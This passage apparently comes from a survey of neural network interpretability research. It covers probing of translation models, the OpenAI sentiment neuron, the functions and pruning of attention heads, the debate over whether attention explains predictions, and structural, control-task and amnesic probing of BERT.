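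Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, trained translation systems on TED talks in several languages, froze the encoders and probed each layer for parts of speech and word forms. In two-layer networks, the first layer gave better results than the second in every case, but adding the second layer improved translation, by 1.11 BLEU from Arabic to Hebrew in one version. They inferred that lower layers represent word structure and higher layers word meaning, though these experiments tested only the part about structure.

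Translating into English gave better Arabic representations than translating into German or Hebrew, although Belinkov and colleagues had expected a target language with many word forms to teach an encoder more about Arabic word forms. One possible reason was that the English system translated better. To check this, they trained a network to reproduce Arabic sentences. It did so almost perfectly, but its representations gave worse probe results. They concluded that a better system learns more informative representations only if it has to translate. All three probing studies were planned and descriptive.

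### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that a language model had a single unit for sentiment. They wanted to learn, without labels, a representation of text good enough for classifying reviews as positive or negative. They thought earlier attempts had failed partly because those networks had trained on novels, which contain few opinions about products, so they trained theirs on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes of text.

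The model was an LSTM variant with one layer of 4,096 units, trained only to predict the next byte, which for ordinary English text means the next character. It went through the reviews once, which took about a month on four graphics processors. The researchers then froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its cell values at the end of each labelled review or sentence. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, this classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.2 percent for the best earlier system, a combination of 30 models. It beat all previous results even when trained on only a few hundred labelled examples.

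They reported that they found the unit while trying to explain why so few labels were enough. Their classifier used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. This penalty is known to help when most of the inputs are irrelevant, and it had worked best when labels were scarce. This led them to check how much each unit contributed to the classifications, and they found one that corresponded directly to sentiment. They had been looking for information about sentiment but had not expected to find nearly all of it in a single unit.

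After the model had processed film reviews from IMDb, the unit's values formed two separate peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. Classifying reviews by applying a threshold to this one value gave 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent using all 4,096 units. The best system at the time, which had also used labelled reviews in training, reached 94.09 percent. The unit's value also changed during a review, following the sentiment of the passage the model was processing.

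These results were descriptive, but Radford and colleagues also ran a causal test. They held the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews one byte at a time. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced "A waste of time and money." All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. The researchers suggested this might reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published five samples of each kind and no success rate, so the test shows that the unit influences the text but not how reliably. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) used the same method to give fake reviews a chosen sentiment.

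Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the model represented sentiment so cleanly. Knowing whether a review is favourable probably helps to predict its next words, which would explain why the model learned sentiment but not why it used a single unit. They suggested that the LSTM's gates, which act on each cell separately, may lead the network to store a concept in one cell. They regarded the unit as a scaled-up version of the cells that Karpathy and colleagues had found tracking quotations and line length.

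## What attention heads in transformers were found to do, 2017 to 2020

The transformer was introduced as a translation system two months after OpenAI's report on the sentiment unit. It had six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Encoder self-attention passed information between the words of the source sentence, and decoder self-attention passed information to each word of the translation from the words before it. Encoder–decoder attention passed information from the source to the translation, much as in Bahdanau and colleagues' 2014 system. Each layer had eight heads for each kind of attention it used, for a total of 48 heads of each kind.

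### Why the transformer has several heads

A single attention head returns one weighted average, which mixes information from the positions it attends to. *Attention Is All You Need* gives this as the reason for using several heads, each of which can attend to different positions and draw on different kinds of information.

Suppose a head processing "bites" in "dog bites man" gives "dog" and "man" a weight of 0.5 each, and their values are (4, 0) and (0, 2). The head outputs (2, 1). If the values carry no information about position, "man bites dog" produces the same output. With two heads, one can attend to the word before the verb and the other to the word after it. The layer joins their outputs end to end, giving (4, 0, 0, 2) for the first sentence and (0, 2, 4, 0) for the second.

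Extra heads add almost no computation, because the transformer divides the 512 numbers of the hidden state among them, 64 for each of eight heads. The Google researchers trained versions with different numbers of heads to translate from English to German. The model with one head scored 24.9 BLEU, those with eight or 16 scored 25.8, and the one with 32 scored 25.4. Having several heads therefore helped, but comparing whole models does not show what any one head does.

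"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) mentions as a "side benefit" that self-attention could make models easier to interpret. It claims that individual heads clearly learn different tasks, many of them apparently related to grammar and meaning. The appendix contains a few attention maps from the encoder's fifth layer. In one, many heads processing "making" attend to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads processing "its" have sharply focused attention weights and are "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a pronoun refers to.

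These descriptions were based on a handful of sentences and were a by-product of work on translation. The researchers did not measure how often a head behaved this way, compare the head with a simple rule such as "choose the previous word", or remove a head to see what happened to the translation.

### Heads that follow grammatical relations

In 2019, several groups studied why BERT and similar models worked so well. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 attention heads in the smaller version of BERT, 12 in each of its 12 layers. BERT learned from 3.3 billion tokens of English without grammatical labels, mainly by filling in hidden words.

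Clark and colleagues ran the model on newspaper sentences that linguists had marked with grammatical relations. For each attention head and each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction and checked it against the marked relation. They compared each head with the best fixed rule, such as "choose the word two places to the left". This rule finds the verb that goes with "door" in "opened the door" but fails in "opened the old door".

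| Relation | Best head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("the", "door") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb ("door", "opened") | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |

Most of these grammatical relations had a different best head, and Clark and colleagues cautioned that no individual head captured sentence structure as a whole. The best single head correctly picked out the word that each word grammatically depends on 34.5 percent of the time, compared with 26.3 percent for always choosing the next word. Some heads did little better than a fixed rule even on their best relation.

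To measure what the heads encode together, researchers trained a probe on the attention weights of all 144 heads plus a word vector for each word. The probe found the right word 77 percent of the time, but only 30 percent of the time on a version of BERT with random weights everywhere except in its word and position vectors. A network that used only word vectors and distances got 58 percent. Most of the probe's success therefore came from what BERT had learned in training.

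One head also linked phrases that refer to the same person or thing, choosing a correct earlier phrase 65 percent of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier phrase was right 27 percent of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52 percent. A system of four hand-written rules was right 69 percent of the time.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, had found similar heads a month earlier in the encoders of translation systems. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10 percent higher than that of the best fixed position. In a system trained to translate English film subtitles into Russian, when processing a verb, one head gave its highest weight to the subject 77 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the fixed position. In a system trained on WMT, a standard collection of translated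 text, the figures were 45 and 35 percent. Voita and colleagues suggested that the subtitles required more attention to subjects because 53 percent of the subjects in them were in the first or second person, such as "I" and "you", compared with 9 percent in WMT.

Both groups had looked for grammatical relations on purpose. Their measurements supported the 2017 claim that some heads follow grammar, but were still descriptive.

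Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, had less success finding heads that link verbs with subjects or pronouns with nouns. Their candidate heads mostly attended to neighbouring words, and in English these related words are often neighbours. Clark and colleagues' fixed rules were a way to test whether a head follows the grammatical relation or only attends to nearby words.

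Kovaleva and colleagues also tested the heads for relations of meaning, such as the one between an emotion and the person who feels it. They used 473 short sentences in which the related words were at least two tokens apart. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with average weights of 0.20 and 0.21 on the related words. In "He was becoming agitated", both heads gave "he" a high weight when processing "agitated". The researchers called this limited evidence.

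### Neighbours, rare words and separators

Much of the attention in these models is unrelated to grammar. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention over the whole text, putting at most about 10 percent on any one token.

Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its highest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90 percent of the time. These heads were among the most important to the translation as measured by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the predicted word's score, layer by layer, among the parts of the network that produced it. If two parts add 3 and 1 to a total of 4, they receive three quarters and one quarter of that total's share of the score.

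In the first layer of every translation system, the same method identified one head that gave its highest weight to rare words. In the subtitle system, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words, this head gave the most weight to the rarest token in the sentence 66 percent of the time and to one of the two rarest 83 percent of the time. Unlike the positional heads, it did not put most of its weight on a single token.

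In BERT, however, more than half of the attention in the middle layers (6 to 10) went to the separator token, which follows each piece of text in the input and has no meaning of its own. Clark and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia samples of up to 128 tokens. Each sample had two separators, which would have received about 1/64 of the attention if it had been spread evenly.

Clark and colleagues proposed that a head gives its weight to the separator when the head's function does not apply to the word being processed. Attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere. The head that links direct objects to verbs fits this account, because it gave most of its weight to the separator when processing words other than nouns. Another possible explanation was that the separator collects information about the whole text for other heads to use. In that case, heads processing the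 separator should draw on many words, but over 90 percent of their attention went to the two separators.

They also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's prediction penalty. From layer 5 onwards, changes in attention to the separator had very little effect. This supports their explanation, though the calculation only covers small changes. Researchers later found similar tokens in large language models and called them attention sinks.

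Kovaleva and colleagues estimated how common such patterns were. They used versions of BERT adapted to seven language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five types and trained an image classifier to sort the rest:

- vertical stripes, where every word draws on the same few tokens
- diagonal lines, where each word draws on its neighbours
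- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where words draw on others in the same sentence
- irregular patterns that depend on the input

Kovaleva and colleagues thought the irregular attention maps were the most likely to reflect grammar or meaning. These made up 32 to 61 percent of the maps, depending on the task, and they treated that figure as an upper limit on the share of maps that could contain such information. The vertical stripes fell almost entirely on the separator and on a special token at the start of the input, although the researchers had expected some to mark important words such as nouns or negations.

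### Removing heads

In May 2019, two groups independently tested how transformers perform with some of their heads removed. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models by multiplying their output by zero, with no further training. Their English–French translation model had 16 heads per layer and scored 36.05 BLEU. Only eight of its 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and four of those removals improved the translations.

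Michel and colleagues then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. For most layers, this had little effect on the translation model's performance. But its BLEU score fell by 13.56 points when they did this to the last layer of encoder–decoder attention, and by 1.55 points when they did it to the fifth. In a BERT model adapted to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point, and none of the changes were statistically significant.

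Removing heads from all layers together had a larger effect. If two heads do the same job, a model can lose either one without harm, but not both. To choose which heads to remove first, Michel and colleagues gave each head h a switch ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and computed

I_h = average of |∂L/∂ξ_h|

where L is the model's penalty on one example. They removed the heads with the lowest values first. The translation model could lose about 20 percent of its heads and BERT about 40 percent before performance dropped sharply. Most heads were therefore dispensable one at a time but not all at once.

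Voita and colleagues removed many more, because they let the model adjust. They multiplied the output of each encoder head by a gate g and continued training with a new penalty:

translation penalty + λ Σᵢ P(gᵢ ≠ 0)

The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, so a larger λ removes more heads. A plain count of open gates changes in jumps, which gradient methods cannot handle, so the researchers made the gates random during training. By the end of training, almost every gate was fully open or fully closed. They froze the decoder so that it could not compensate for the removed encoder heads.

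The English–Russian system lost only 0.15 BLEU on WMT text when pruned to 10 of its 48 encoder heads, and 0.25 on subtitles when pruned to four. Pruning removed the heads with recognisable functions last. With 17 heads left, the subtitle system still had heads for every function the researchers had identified. This was the best evidence so far that the heads they had described matter for translation.

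The other 38 heads may still have contributed to the original system. As Voita and colleagues removed heads, some functions moved to the remaining heads, and positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well. Extra heads also seemed to help during training. When the researchers reduced the WMT system to 26 heads across all three kinds of attention, it scored 28.90 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full system. A system with the same 26 heads trained from scratch scored 28.41.

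Both groups found that models depended most on encoder–decoder attention. Michel and colleagues also repeated their test while training a smaller translation system. In the first two passes through the data, all heads seemed about equally important. By the tenth pass, removing up to 40 percent of the heads left the system with at least 85 percent of its score, so the differences in importance had developed during training.

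Kovaleva and colleagues ablated heads in a different way, by giving every word the same attention weight. The head still passed on information but no longer favored some words over others. Disabling either of the two heads that linked related meanings did not lower BERT's accuracy on any of the tasks, so they concluded that the adapted models did not rely on these links. However, they disabled the heads one at a time, so one may have compensated for the other.

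Another pair of heads did matter for rating how similar two sentences are and deciding whether one follows from the other. These heads gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences, so the models were probably comparing the sentences word by word.

Kovaleva and colleagues were surprised to find that disabling some heads improved accuracy in every task, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points in one task. The largest gains came in the two tasks with the least data, where chance affects scores more.

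All three groups had planned to test how important the heads were, but none had expected so many to be dispensable. Clark and colleagues concluded that some heads may have no recognisable function because they have little effect on the model.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The pruning experiments measured what a head contributes over many sentences. Researchers separately disputed whether attention explains a single prediction. For example, if a network gives most of its attention to "brilliant" and classifies a film review as positive, they disagreed about whether that word is the reason.

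Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. They reasoned that if the weights did explain a prediction, they would agree with other measures of importance, and different weights would lead to a different prediction. They mainly studied LSTMs with a single attention layer, trained to classify texts or answer questions, so their networks were neither transformers nor language models.

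To test the first requirement, they compared the attention weights with two other measures: the gradient, a rate of change like Li and colleagues' saliency, and the change in the output when one word is left out. The weights correlated only weakly with either measure, while the two measures agreed much better with each other. *Attention is not Explanation* reports that the weights matched these measures more closely in a simple network that processes each word separately.

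For the second requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and changed only its attention weights. They first shuffled the weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost the same. They often found them. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the score for "positive" is the weighted sum of one number from each word's hidden state:

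| Word | Number | Original weight | Altered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| and | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| moving | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| performances | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The original weights give a score of 2.98, which σ converts to a probability of 0.952. The altered weights give a score of 2.86 and a probability of 0.946. The numbers are similar because the LSTM, like Bahdanau and colleagues' encoder, has already spread information about "brilliant" to the other words' hidden states.

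Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, argued that an explanation must reflect the model's real reasons as well as make sense to people. But they held attention to a lower standard, asking only whether its weights correctly rank by importance the hidden states that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words the information in those states came from.

In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith tested networks that sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. They set one attention weight to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one, so weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 became 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights indicate what matters to the output. But in at least 84 percent of the texts in each data set, removing either one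 left the decision the same.

Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights from highest to lowest until the model's decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. It took fewer than removing weights in random order, but removing them in order of their gradients often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models whose hidden states included context, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

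In August 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights, because a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and with 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, it is unsurprising that other weights can give the same output.

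They also rejected the requirement that an explanation be unique. In their view, attention provides an explanation of a prediction, and the existence of another set of weights does not make that explanation wrong.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using LSTMs that gave yes-or-no answers. First, they trained networks with equal attention weights on all words. For two collections of news articles, this lowered the score by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so attention was hardly needed and these texts could not be used to settle the question. Second, they trained the same network from eight different random starts to measure how much attention weights normally vary. The weights stayed similar for short film-review sentences but varied a lot for hospital records of patients without diabetes.

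Third, they trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and gave it fixed attention weights from other sources. If the LSTM's weights mark important words, they should help this network too. Fourth, they trained a complete LSTM to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. Such networks existed, but their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave these weights to the simple network as well. Its scores are F1 scores, which combine how many of its positive answers are right with how many of the true positives it finds:

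| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task and were more useful than the alternatives on all but the anaemia records. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter, beyond their role in one network. This does not prove that the LSTM made any given prediction because of the words with the highest weights.

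"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" agreed on more than their titles suggest. Neither claimed that a high attention weight proves that a word caused a prediction. They disagreed about whether an explanation has to be unique, which is a question of definition that experiments cannot settle. Their results came from recurrent networks with one attention layer, so they did not directly apply to the many heads and layers of BERT. Clark and colleagues responded that they were studying what a model had learned, so a head that follows a grammatical relation would be an important finding to them even if the model did not always use it.

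### What later work confirmed and revised

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) takes it as established that heads specialise and that some can be pruned safely, and offers a theoretical explanation for both. On the task it analyses, performance depends mainly on the total number of dimensions in the key vectors of all heads. Dividing these dimensions among several heads reduces interference between different relations, but a head with too few dimensions cannot represent a relation well.

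*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) repeats the pruning experiment in a simplified model where the number of hidden features is known. With H heads and F features, about H − F heads could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. This held for variants of softmax that let a head lower its weights when it finds nothing relevant. With ordinary softmax, such heads had to put their weight on irrelevant tokens, which fits Clark and colleagues' explanation of why heads attend to the separator.

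Other work revised the idea that each head has a fixed, independent function. Research on induction heads found that some heads depend on heads in earlier layers, and a 2025 study by Nam and colleagues found that a head's effect can depend on the context and on other heads.

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions did more to improve methods than to settle the question. In 2020, Goro Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed attention using the size of the vectors that the weights multiply as well as the weights themselves. The same year, Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova asked why researchers should use attention to measure a word's importance when gradients and similar methods were designed for that purpose. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, and *Attention Meets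 Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites researchers who argue that the value of these patterns as explanations depends heavily on the task.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. In the hardest cases, the attention the model gave to the forbidden word and to "Do not" did not predict whether it would break the instruction. Average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

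## What the hidden states of BERT and its contemporaries encode, 2018 to 2021

Besides studying BERT's attention heads, researchers probed the hidden states of BERT and similar models soon after the models appeared in 2018, as they had with recurrent networks. They recovered a great deal of grammatical information, but it was unclear how much a successful probe proves.

### From one vector per word to one per context

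Word2vec assigns a vector h to each word w separately, while ELMo and BERT assign vectors to all the words of a text together. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post from 2019, expresses the difference as two functions:

f(w) = h

f(w₁, …, w_N) = (h₁, …, h_N)

ELMo, which Matthew Peters and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes the second kind of function with LSTMs. Like Bahdanau and colleagues' translation encoder, it processes the text in both directions and joins the results. It has two layers for each direction. BERT uses attention instead of LSTMs and has 12 or 24 layers. Developers used both models to improve programs for tasks such as question answering.

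A model could give "bank" two vectors, one for rivers and one for money, or a new vector in every sentence. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, tested which of these ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 do. He collected sentences that share a word, such as "dog", and computed the average cosine similarity between that word's vectors in different sentences. In all three models, this similarity was generally lower in higher layers, so the vectors there depended more on context. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest similarities, although they do not have many distinct senses. The variety of a word's contexts therefore seems to matter more than its number of senses.

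Ethayarajh corrected these figures by subtracting the average cosine similarity between random words in each layer. He had to do this because the vectors were very unevenly spread. If they pointed equally in all directions, that average would be 0, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A similarity of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" would mean little dependence on context if random words averaged 0, but a lot if they averaged 0.99.

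He had set out to measure how much the vectors depended on context, and the extent of the unevenness surprised him. Vectors that are unevenly distributed can still carry different information. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions.

After a similar correction, the main direction of variation in a word's vectors accounted for less than 5 percent of their variance on average, so a single fixed vector would be a poor substitute for them. Even so, this main direction did better than GloVe on many standard tests when Ethayarajh used it as an ordinary word vector.

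### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT's layers

Traditional language software processed text in a pipeline, first labelling parts of speech, then working out the structure of the sentence, and later dealing with meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the layers of BERT that hold the information for each stage. Earlier work by Peters and colleagues had suggested that lower layers encode local grammar and higher layers encode more complex meaning.

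Tenney and colleagues froze BERT and trained probes for eight tasks. Each probe received only the vectors for the words in question, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. In one of two methods for locating each task within BERT, the probe learned a weighted sum of all the layers, and the weights showed which layers were most useful.

In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each layer improved the score. Suppose a probe scores 80 from the word vectors alone, 86 with layer 1 added and 88 with layer 2 as well. The gains are 6 and 2, so the average layer at which BERT supplies the missing information is

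(1 × 6 + 2 × 2) / (6 + 2) = 1.25

Both measures gave the same general order, roughly that of the traditional pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical relations between words, who did what to whom, and finally which phrases refer to the same thing. The exact layers differed between the two measures. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues thought shortcuts solve many easy examples in the early layers. Names of people and places fitted the order poorly, because probes could label many of them from layer 1 but others only from much later layers.

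Some individual sentences also departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. In later layers, they identified it as the thing being "smoked" and then relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory.

Later studies complicated the order further. *What's so special about BERT's layers? (2020)* found that the weights peaked in earlier layers in a multilingual BERT than in a Dutch one. It also pointed out that different parts of speech may require different layers, which a single figure for the whole task would hide. *A Matter of Framing (2020)* found that the results also depend on which linguistic theory the labels come from.

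### Syntax trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between hidden states encode whole trees of this kind.

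Hidden states also carry other information, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix B, which is the same for every sentence. Training adjusts B on sentences with known trees so that, for every pair of words i and j,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

The left side is the squared distance between the two vectors after multiplication by B. In this invented example, B simply drops the third number:

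| Word | Hidden state | After B |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0) |
| chase | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| cats | (0, 1, 9) | (0, 1) |

Before multiplication, the squared distance is 10 between "dogs" and "chase", 18 between "dogs" and "cats", and 50 between "chase" and "cats". Joining the closest words would wrongly link "dogs" to "cats". After multiplication, the squared distances are 1, 2 and 1, in the same order. These match the tree, because both nouns depend on the verb.

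Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked considerably better than plain ones. The reason may be geometric. If every link in the parse tree has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Plain distances cannot match the tree exactly if any word has three or more links.

Hewitt and Manning trained their structural probe on newspaper sentences, then rebuilt the syntax trees of new sentences by joining the words whose transformed vectors were closest. A second probe used the length of each word's transformed vector to predict how far the word was from the root, the word at the top of the tree.

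| Source of the tree | Links correct | Root correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| ELMo with an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT, 12-layer version, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT, 24-layer version, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

The probe's accuracy on the untrained LSTM layer shows how much it can achieve without anything learned from context. With ELMo's trained layer, the probe got 17 percentage points more of the links right. Accuracy stopped improving once B produced vectors of 64 to 128 numbers, so the probe needed only a small part of the space of hidden states, which have 768 or 1,024 numbers.

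Hewitt and Manning had looked for this structure on purpose, but its accuracy surprised them. They developed the hypothesis while studying LSTMs such as ELMo, then applied it to BERT unchanged. They compared the finding, which was descriptive, to the discovery of analogies in word vectors.

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser (2020)* compared the probe with a simple parser of the same size, trained on the same hidden states. The parser got 11.1 percentage points more of the links right in English, though the probe was better at ranking the distances between words. The hidden states therefore contain information about syntax that distances do not capture. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models (2024)* noted that squared distances can represent whether two words are linked, but not also the type and direction of the link, and used the angles between vectors to add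 these.

*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT (2020)* found that the model encodes trees in roughly the same part of the space for different languages. *Derivational Probing (2025)* combined the structural probe with Tenney and colleagues' average layer to follow how BERT builds a tree. Researchers still use the original method on large language models, as in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies (2026)*.

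### Good scores from untrained networks

Alain and Bengio's probes had done well on an untrained image network, and probes of language networks gave similar results. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten tests for sentence vectors. One test was to detect whether a word had been replaced with an unlikely one, such as "spoonful" for "ploy". On this test, probes of one type of LSTM got 73.3 percent right when its weights were random and 73.2 percent after it had learned to translate into French. When the task was to sort sentences into eight classes by the depth of their syntax trees, probes got 46.2 percent right on the random network and 41.6 percent on a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

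These networks received pretrained word vectors, so their input was already informative. Conneau and colleagues also thought that the LSTM's design must favour useful sentence vectors, since word vectors and positions alone did not seem to explain the result on replaced words.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found a similar problem when they probed LSTMs for parts of speech and for 1,327 finer grammatical labels. An untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind the best language model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on the finer labels. Training the probes on less data partly addressed this. With 1 percent of the usual data, the untrained network did worse than choosing each word's most common label, while the best language model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer labels.

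They suspected that an untrained network with random weights preserves the identity of neighbouring words, so that a probe with enough data can memorise combinations of words and their labels. To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the hidden state. The untrained network did better on this task than any trained one, so the trained models' good scores on grammar were not just due to memorised neighbours.

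### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured memorisation directly. For part-of-speech tagging, they made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "ran" receives the preposition tag, for example, the right answer for "ran" is "preposition" in every sentence. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

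These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe predicted random tags almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned. The smaller probes memorised less and were just as accurate on the real task. For syntax, the control task randomly assigned each word a link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and kept that rule for every occurrence of the word. A probe with 1,000 hidden units got 92.3 percent of the real links right and 93.0 percent of the random ones.

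Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than from its second (96.6 percent), but selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4 compared with 26.0). The first layer may score higher on accuracy only because it is closer to the input, which makes words easier to recognise. Claims about the order of tasks in BERT have the same problem if they rest on accuracy alone.

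Selectivity also provided evidence in favour of probing. A probe on an untrained LSTM layer scored 96.3 percent, nearly as high as one on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was lower, at 20.6. Probes on the trained layer depended less on recognising words, so Hewitt and Liang concluded that those probes must rely on something the layer had learned.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* objected that control tasks do not resemble language. A real tagger must decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in each sentence, while a control task gives the word the same tag everywhere, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's tag. The paper argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because they want to know how much information the vectors contain. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* found that accuracy on a control task fell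 substantially when the model's weights were random, which means that control tasks measure the model's vectors as well as the probe.

### Removing a property

Even a selective probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the last hidden states and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions it used from every vector. They repeated this with new probes until a probe did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. Each step resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' removal of a gender direction from word vectors.

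Removing many directions from a vector damages it regardless of what those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
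|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the boundaries of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions.

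The evidence is strongest for parts of speech, where removing the information lowered BERT's accuracy far more than random removal did. When the researchers gave the 12 part-of-speech types back to BERT as extra input and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered to 97.3 percent, so losing this information was enough to explain the drop.

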